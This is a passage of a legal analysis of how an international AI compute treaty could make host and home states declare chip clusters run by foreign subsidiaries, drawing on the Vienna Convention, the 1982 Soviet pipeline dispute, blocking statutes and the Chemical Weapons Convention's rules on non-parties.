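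Drafters could combine the fallback with the identifier. H would always list the shared cluster in its register, but in a separate column that the treaty body normally leaves out of the total. If T also listed the cluster, the body would count 900,000 units for H and 300,000 for T. If T left it out, the body would find only one entry for the identifier, count the 100,000 units in H's separate column, and ask T for an explanation. The total would be 1.2 million in both cases.

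## When the host state or the home state is outside the treaty

The four rules for deciding which state declares a cluster work only between states that have joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 (United Nations, 1980) lets a non-party take on a single duty if the parties intended the provision to create it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing.

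A host state could therefore stay outside an AI treaty and still promise in a letter to declare its clusters. Taiwan has a similar arrangement for nuclear material. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues note that it admits inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

If a state refuses, the parties' main legal route is the United Nations (UN) Security Council. UN members agreed when they joined to carry out the Council's binding decisions, so the Council could order a non-party to declare its clusters. Any of the five permanent members could veto the order, and a non-party might ignore it.

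### Four combinations of party and non-party

In the example of H and T, a company from H controls a subsidiary that runs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in T. The table shows who can be made to declare it.

| Host state T | Home state H | Who can be obliged to declare | Who can let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | T, H or both, depending on the treaty | T, which has agreed to |
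| Party | Non-party | T, if the treaty gives host states the duty | T, which has agreed to |
| Non-party | Party | H, if the treaty gives home states the duty | T, if it chooses to |
| Non-party | Non-party | Nobody | T, if it chooses to |

If both states are outside the treaty, the parties must rely on intelligence and the chip sellers' export records. Article X of the November draft encourages, but does not require, parties to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-parties. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, may also ask a non-party for information, but the non-party doesn't have to answer.

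The choice of rule matters most when the host state, T, is outside the treaty and the home state, H, is inside it. H has 900,000 units on its territory, and T has 300,000, of which the subsidiary runs 100,000. If only host states declare, H declares its 900,000 units and the 300,000 in T go undeclared. If H must also declare what its companies control abroad, it adds the subsidiary's 100,000, a third of the missing units. The 200,000 that T's own firms run go undeclared under either rule.

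### A party's company in a non-party host

The home state can order the parent company to file a company report on the cluster and can punish it at home for refusing, but it can't send anyone to check the report. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, treats this limit, familiar from the *Lotus* judgment, as settled law.

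The parent could supply some evidence without an inspection by hiring an audit firm to count the chips, or by sending H readings from the software that manages them. Private auditors exercise no government power, so they would need T's permission only if T's own law required it. But the parent would be choosing and paying the people who checked its report, and T could refuse them visas. The treaty body should therefore mark such an entry as unverified, to distinguish it from entries that inspectors have confirmed.

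Much depends on whether T tolerates the reports. If T makes it a crime to disclose details of its data centers, the subsidiary's managers risk prosecution in T for sending the information, while the parent risks a fine in H for not having it. European companies faced conflicting legal demands of this kind in 1982.

### The Soviet pipeline dispute

On December 30, 1981, the Reagan administration tightened controls on trade with the Soviet Union in response to the repression of the Polish trade union Solidarity. It wanted to keep the Soviets from getting equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the controls to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies using American technology under license.

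*Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) describes one of these subsidiaries, Dresser (France), a French company that Dresser Industries of Dallas owned through a company in Liechtenstein. Dresser (France) had agreed to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline, using technology that its American parent had licensed to it in 1976. The US government forbade the delivery, but the French government requisitioned the compressors and ordered the company to deliver them. The company's employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the French order.

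Dresser (France) shipped three compressors on August 26. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department asked for an order barring the company from transactions in American goods and technical data, and got it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas. It issued similar orders against companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany.

Dresser argued that the French government had left its subsidiary no choice. The US government replied that the company had not tried to avoid the French order and had encouraged France to issue it. An American court refused to suspend the penalties. The same suspicion would arise over compute, since a company that disliked reporting could quietly ask T for a secrecy law. H might excuse the parent only if the parent had asked T for permission to disclose and could show that T refused.

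The European Community (1982) called the American measures unlawful because they regulated companies that were neither American nor in the United States. It also pointed out that US law penalized American companies for joining certain foreign boycotts, so the United States was treating European companies in a way it would not accept for its own.

Courts in the host state can go further than a diplomatic protest. When Sensor Nederland's French customer sued over the undelivered sensors, the District Court in The Hague refused to give effect to the American order and told Sensor to deliver. In its judgment of September 17, published as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), the court found that none of the grounds it considered applied: nationality, the protective principle (threats to a state's security) and the effects doctrine (substantial effects on its territory).

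The United States lifted the controls on November 13, less than five months after it had extended them. Britain's prime minister told Parliament that this would free British companies from the "heavy penalties" they had incurred for trying to fulfil their contracts (Hansard 1982). Lifting the controls did not settle the legal question, but it shows how hard such a claim is to maintain when several allied governments oppose it at once.

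A duty to report would be easier to defend than a ban on sales, because the subsidiary could obey it without breaking a contract. But if T had forbidden disclosure, a court in T would probably apply T's law instead of helping H enforce the duty, just as the Dutch court rejected the American order.

### Blocking laws in the EU and China

Some governments have since passed general laws against foreign orders of this kind. Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) describes the EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, which was meant to protect EU companies from other countries' extraterritorial laws. It at first mainly targeted US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. EU companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission authorizes it, and they can sue for losses those laws cause.

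The EU blocking statute covers an American company's subsidiary if it is incorporated in the EU, but generally not a branch. It also applies only to laws listed in its annex, so it would not apply to an American law requiring reports on clusters abroad until the EU added that law, as it did with reimposed Iran sanctions in 2018.

European companies often obey American sanctions anyway. A Dutch firm, Pipe Survey, suspended a contract to inspect pipelines in Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. According to Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds "force majeure" argument inadmissible*, a Rotterdam court ruled in 2020 that the risk of sanctions alone did not excuse the firm. The offshore company Allseas stopped work on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline almost immediately when the United States merely threatened sanctions, as Voetelink recounts. A data center operator that depended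 on American chips might make the same choice, whatever a court in T later decided.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is more relevant to declarations because it restricts the sharing of information. Article 36 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. In serious cases, the authorities can impose a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can suspend the business or revoke its licenses. Suspension would be a much greater threat to a large cluster than the fine.

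It is unclear whether Article 36 covers a foreign commerce ministry's request for serial numbers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export law as well as writing it, so a cautious manager in Shanghai would ask permission before answering. The article probably doesn't cover invoices that the parent has always kept in California. Purchase records held at headquarters are therefore a safer source for H than an inventory that exists only in the host state.

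The November draft relies on China as a founding party, and Article 36 provides for requests under treaties that China has joined, so the law would be less of an obstacle under the draft than it may seem. It is more useful here as an example of what a host state outside the treaty could enact.

H's courts would decide the matter for themselves. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to produce evidence despite a French law against disclosure. American courts may still weigh the two states' interests before using that power. The European Community cited a list of factors from an American restatement of the law, including each state's vital interests, the hardship for the person caught between them, and how much of the required conduct would take place in the other state. H would have a good case for demanding the parent's own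 purchase records, but a weaker one if a manager in T had to break the law there to compile the answer.

### Consent clauses and orders to the parent

Before its company builds anything, H could try to settle the matter through an investment agreement stating that the subsidiary will report its chips and admit inspectors. H would need to determine who has to sign the agreement.

A promise by the subsidiary alone would not be enough. By 1982 some European companies had agreed in private contracts to follow American export rules. The European Community argued that such clauses could not give the United States jurisdiction, and that a company could not stop its own state from objecting. This was one side's argument in a trade dispute, but the second point is hard to rebut, since the right to keep foreign officials out of T belongs to T. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 has the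 same limit. Neither government is a party to it, so the agreement alone can't oblige the UAE to admit anyone.

T's government itself would have to consent. If it consented in a contract with the parent company and later passed a secrecy law, the company might win compensation in arbitration, but the treaty body would still lack the information. An agreement between H and T would be better, because T could not use a secrecy law to justify breaking a treaty. H would have the most bargaining power before the chips arrived.

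H's other option is a reporting law that requires only the parent to disclose what it knows or has a right to learn. This avoids the objection that H is treating a company from T as its own national. The pipeline rules, by contrast, applied directly to the subsidiary, Dresser (France), and the Commerce Department punished it.

Working through the parent company doesn't remove the practical conflict. The US government did so in the Fruehauf case of the 1960s, and a French court still put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary. Reporting is less exposed to this conflict because the parent can answer partly from its own files. If T cut off the flow of information on March 1, the parent could still report the chips as they stood on February 28, but that list would be of limited use after a year or two of purchases and repairs. H should therefore require a full inventory from the start and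 treat a break in the updates as a warning, even if the parent is not to blame.

### Reincorporation and sale to a local owner

A company that finds the reports too burdensome can try to end H's claim. It might set up a new parent in U, another non-party, and exchange its shareholders' shares for shares in the new parent. The same people would own and manage the business, but under an incorporation test the group's home state would now be U.

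Tax authorities already deal with this maneuver. Since 2004, American tax law has treated some companies that reincorporate abroad as still American if the old shareholders keep at least 80% of the new parent and the group does little business in its new country. A compute treaty could adopt a similar rule, so that H's duty would continue until control of the company changed.

A sale to a local owner is harder to deal with. If the parent sells its 60% stake to a fund in T, both the owner and the site are outside the treaty, and there may be no party left to declare the cluster. The parent might still run the data center under a management contract, which would leave H's engineers in charge of machines no longer listed in H's register.

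| Change | Rule based on the parent's place of incorporation | Rule based on control, including day-to-day operation | Rule based on who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent reincorporates in U but its owners and managers stay in H | H's duty ends | H's duty continues | The supplier's state keeps its duty |
| The parent sells to a fund in T but still runs the cluster | H's duty ends | H's duty continues | The supplier's state keeps its duty |
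| The parent sells and leaves | H's duty ends | H's duty ends | The supplier's state keeps its duty |
| The new owner replaces the chips with ones from a non-party | H has no duty | H has no duty | The duty ends for the replaced chips |

The table assumes that H and the supplier's state are both parties to the treaty. A rule based on control follows the business more closely than one based on incorporation, but it still stops applying when the company really leaves. A rule based on the supplier still applies after any sale, but a supplier that knows what it shipped may know nothing about who runs the chips three years later. The law also limits how much the supplier's state can demand. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, argues that rules on foreign-made goods are lawful only if the regulating state has a genuine link to what it regulates. That link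 is easier to show for an exporter's report of a sale than for a later owner's reports on the same chips.

The treaty could also control the sale itself. The November draft requires parties to get approval before selling or transferring AI chips to a non-party or to an entity outside a party. But when the parent sells its shares in the subsidiary, the subsidiary still owns the chips, and a lawyer could argue that nobody has transferred them. The treaty should define a transfer to include a change of control over the company that owns the chips. H could then refuse the sale or require a final inventory before it went through.

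### The draft agreement's answer: no chips for non-parties

Scher and colleagues deal with non-parties mainly by cutting off their supply of AI chips. Article I of the draft would let only parties carry out supervised AI activities, or own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, sales of AI chips within and between parties would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-parties, or to entities outside a party, would have a presumption of denial.

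The rules would be stricter for the machines that make chips. Even a sale from one party to another would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, because a state might join, build factories and then withdraw. Other advanced chips, such as those in phones, could go to non-parties only if the treaty body authorized and tracked the sale.

Under these rules, the subsidiary in T could not expand its cluster with chips from any treaty party, including the parent company's home state. Each party would control only exporters on its own territory, so H would not need to regulate anyone in T, which is a considerable legal advantage over the pipeline rules. T might object to the policy, but no general rule of international law obliges one state to sell chips to another.

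The sentence in Article I about who may own chips is more doubtful. T has not consented to it, so T breaks no treaty obligation by keeping its chips. The sentence can only be a promise among the parties about how they will treat T. It also fits the H subsidiary awkwardly, because the subsidiary's controlling owner is from a party but its site is outside the treaty. If "within their jurisdiction" in Article V covers the cluster, H must place it in a facility open to monitoring, which H can't guarantee without T's cooperation. H might then have to make the parent close or sell the cluster, and a sale would give it a worse owner. If the phrase doesn't cover the cluster, H has no duty under Article V for it.

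A presumption of denial can be overcome, which may be the draft's most useful feature for hosts outside the treaty. The treaty body could approve a shipment to T on condition that T declared all its clusters in writing and admitted inspectors. T would then have accepted those duties as Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires, without joining the whole agreement. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as an incentive to join.

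Taiwan would need such an arrangement immediately, because it could not easily join a treaty led by China. Read literally, Article VI would create a presumption against selling it AI chips or new manufacturing equipment. The drafters suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound, but that declaration would have to count as membership for trade as well as for inspections.

Non-parties could also rent computing power from data centers in party states. *If Anyone Builds It* allows this in its version of the notes to Article VI, because the treaty body would be monitoring those chips. It also mentions a ban on remote access as a possible further step. Renting lets a company in T use AI without its own cluster, so a ban would remove one reason for T to accept the limits.

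### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats non-parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has long restricted trade with non-parties, with tighter restrictions on riskier chemicals. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out the rules for the treaty's three schedules of chemicals.

| Goods | Transfers to a non-party |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin | Banned |
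| Schedule 2 chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since April 29, 2000, as are purchases from non-parties |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed with a certificate from the recipient state |
| AI chips under the November draft | Presumption of denial |

The Schedule 2 ban took effect three years after the convention did. Until then, exporters could sell to non-parties that supplied certificates, which gave those governments time to join and buyers time to find other suppliers. The ban has exceptions for some products with low concentrations of the chemicals and for packaged consumer goods.

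For Schedule 3 chemicals, the non-party's government must certify that they are for permitted purposes only and that nobody will transfer them again. It must also state the types and quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. Much of this information would belong in a register of clusters. The certificate shows that treaty members can make sales conditional on such information from governments outside the treaty, though it gives the OPCW no right to visit the buyer.

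Chips fit neither schedule well. They have enormous lawful markets, like Schedule 3 chemicals, but the draft treaty's writers consider the danger at least as great as that of a nerve agent. A treaty with a less drastic aim than stopping superintelligence could use both models, allowing small sales with a certificate and banning sales large enough to build a major cluster. It would have to add up all sales to the same buyer, or the buyer could assemble the cluster from many small orders.

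The convention's ban also covers purchases from non-parties, but Article VI of the draft restricts only what parties sell or transfer. If T built its own chip industry, parties could apparently still buy its products and help finance the industry. Drafters could close this gap, but only if Taiwan's arrangement came first.

Rautenbach and Kumar, who wrote for the OPCW, credit the trade measures with helping to bring in new members. Membership has grown from 87 states in 1997 to 193, but states had many reasons to join, so it is hard to tell how much the bans contributed. The bans may work best once nearly every supplier is a party, because a state outside the treaty then has few sellers left to buy from. An early AI treaty with ten members might leave T with plenty of other suppliers.

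### Chips already installed

A supply ban does not directly affect the 100,000 units the subsidiary already has. Syria, for example, stayed outside the CWC until 2013, and the bans on trade neither revealed nor removed its chemical weapons stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes only when it joined, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to use force.

Scher and colleagues argue that a non-party without new supplies would gradually lose its capacity, because the life cycle of an AI chip is "typically only a few years". This is partly right, but companies usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. The draft would restrict research into better chips, so old ones would take longer to become obsolete. A non-party that couldn't get replacements would have even more reason to keep its existing chips running until they broke.

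If one chip in ten failed each year and the subsidiary couldn't replace any, it would still have about 59,000 of its 100,000 units after five years, enough to pass the draft's banned level of training in under five hours. At that rate, the cluster would take more than 80 years to shrink below the threshold of 16. Failures might accelerate as the chips aged, and a shortage of spare parts could disable whole servers. Even so, the ban would take years to work, which is too slow for a danger that the drafters measure in hours.

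H could act sooner by ordering its company to bring the chips home before the treaty took effect. T could respond as France did in 1982, by requisitioning the equipment or forbidding its export. H would do better to give the order early and quietly, or to offer T something in return, such as continued access to the same computing power from data centers in H. Buyers in T could also stockpile more chips the longer the negotiations lasted.

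The draft has a firmer rule for states that join and later leave. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the withdrawing state must remove its covered clusters from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. A host state that never joined, such as T, did not agree to this rule, so it has fewer obligations than one that joined and left.

As a last resort, Article XII would authorize "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike, including sabotage and the seizure or destruction of clusters. The stated legal basis is the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. The parties would promise not to treat such actions as aggression, but T would not have made that promise. Article 51 of the Charter refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many states deny that it permits force against a danger that has not yet materialized. An undeclared cluster alone would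 be a weak legal basis for an attack. The draft asks for credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence, which the missing inspections would have provided.

### A non-party's company in a party's territory

The reverse case, in which T has joined and H has not, is much easier. T can declare the subsidiary's cluster, require a company report, admit inspectors and seize the chips if the company refuses. H's absence makes little difference, because T needs only its ordinary authority over its own territory. The register would include T's full 300,000 units but not H's 900,000, which no rule for foreign operators could add.

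A treaty that assigned the duty only to home states would waste this advantage. T would declare its own firms' 200,000 units, H would have to declare nothing, and the subsidiary's cluster would go undeclared even though H was ready to open it to inspectors. This is a strong reason to give the host a duty to declare, whatever else the treaty requires.

The draft is less clear on whether the company may operate in T at all. Article VI denies chips to "entities outside a Party State". A subsidiary incorporated and located in T is inside one, so sales to it would have the presumption of approval. A branch is more doubtful, because it is legally part of a company incorporated in H. If H's government owned the company, other parties could argue that a non-party was owning and operating AI chips, contrary to Article I. Such a case is plausible, since state-backed Emirati investors agreed in 2025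 to help finance a large AI campus in France. A workable rule would permit foreign ownership as long as the cluster was in a declared facility and T could shut it down.

H could still make reporting difficult by forbidding the parent to send technical records abroad, as China's law does for data stored in China. T can avoid depending on those records by making the subsidiary keep its own inventory in T as a condition of its license. The training code and data that Article IV requires may be only in H, but T can block the training run until the company submits them.

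Moving the chips would cause another dispute. If the parent wanted to ship 40,000 units from T back to H, the draft would treat this as a transfer to a non-party and presume against it. A company from a non-party could therefore bring its chips into T and might be unable to take them out. T should warn investors of this before they build, because many states have investment treaties that protect foreign companies' property.

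H might invoke such a treaty if T blocked the shipment or seized the cluster. T could not answer that the AI treaty overrode it, because under the Vienna Convention, when two states share only one of two conflicting treaties, that treaty governs their relations. Investment treaties usually leave room for genuine safety regulation, so T might win, but it might instead have to pay compensation for chips that the AI treaty forbade it to release. T would be better placed if it had put the export restriction in the subsidiary's license from the beginning.
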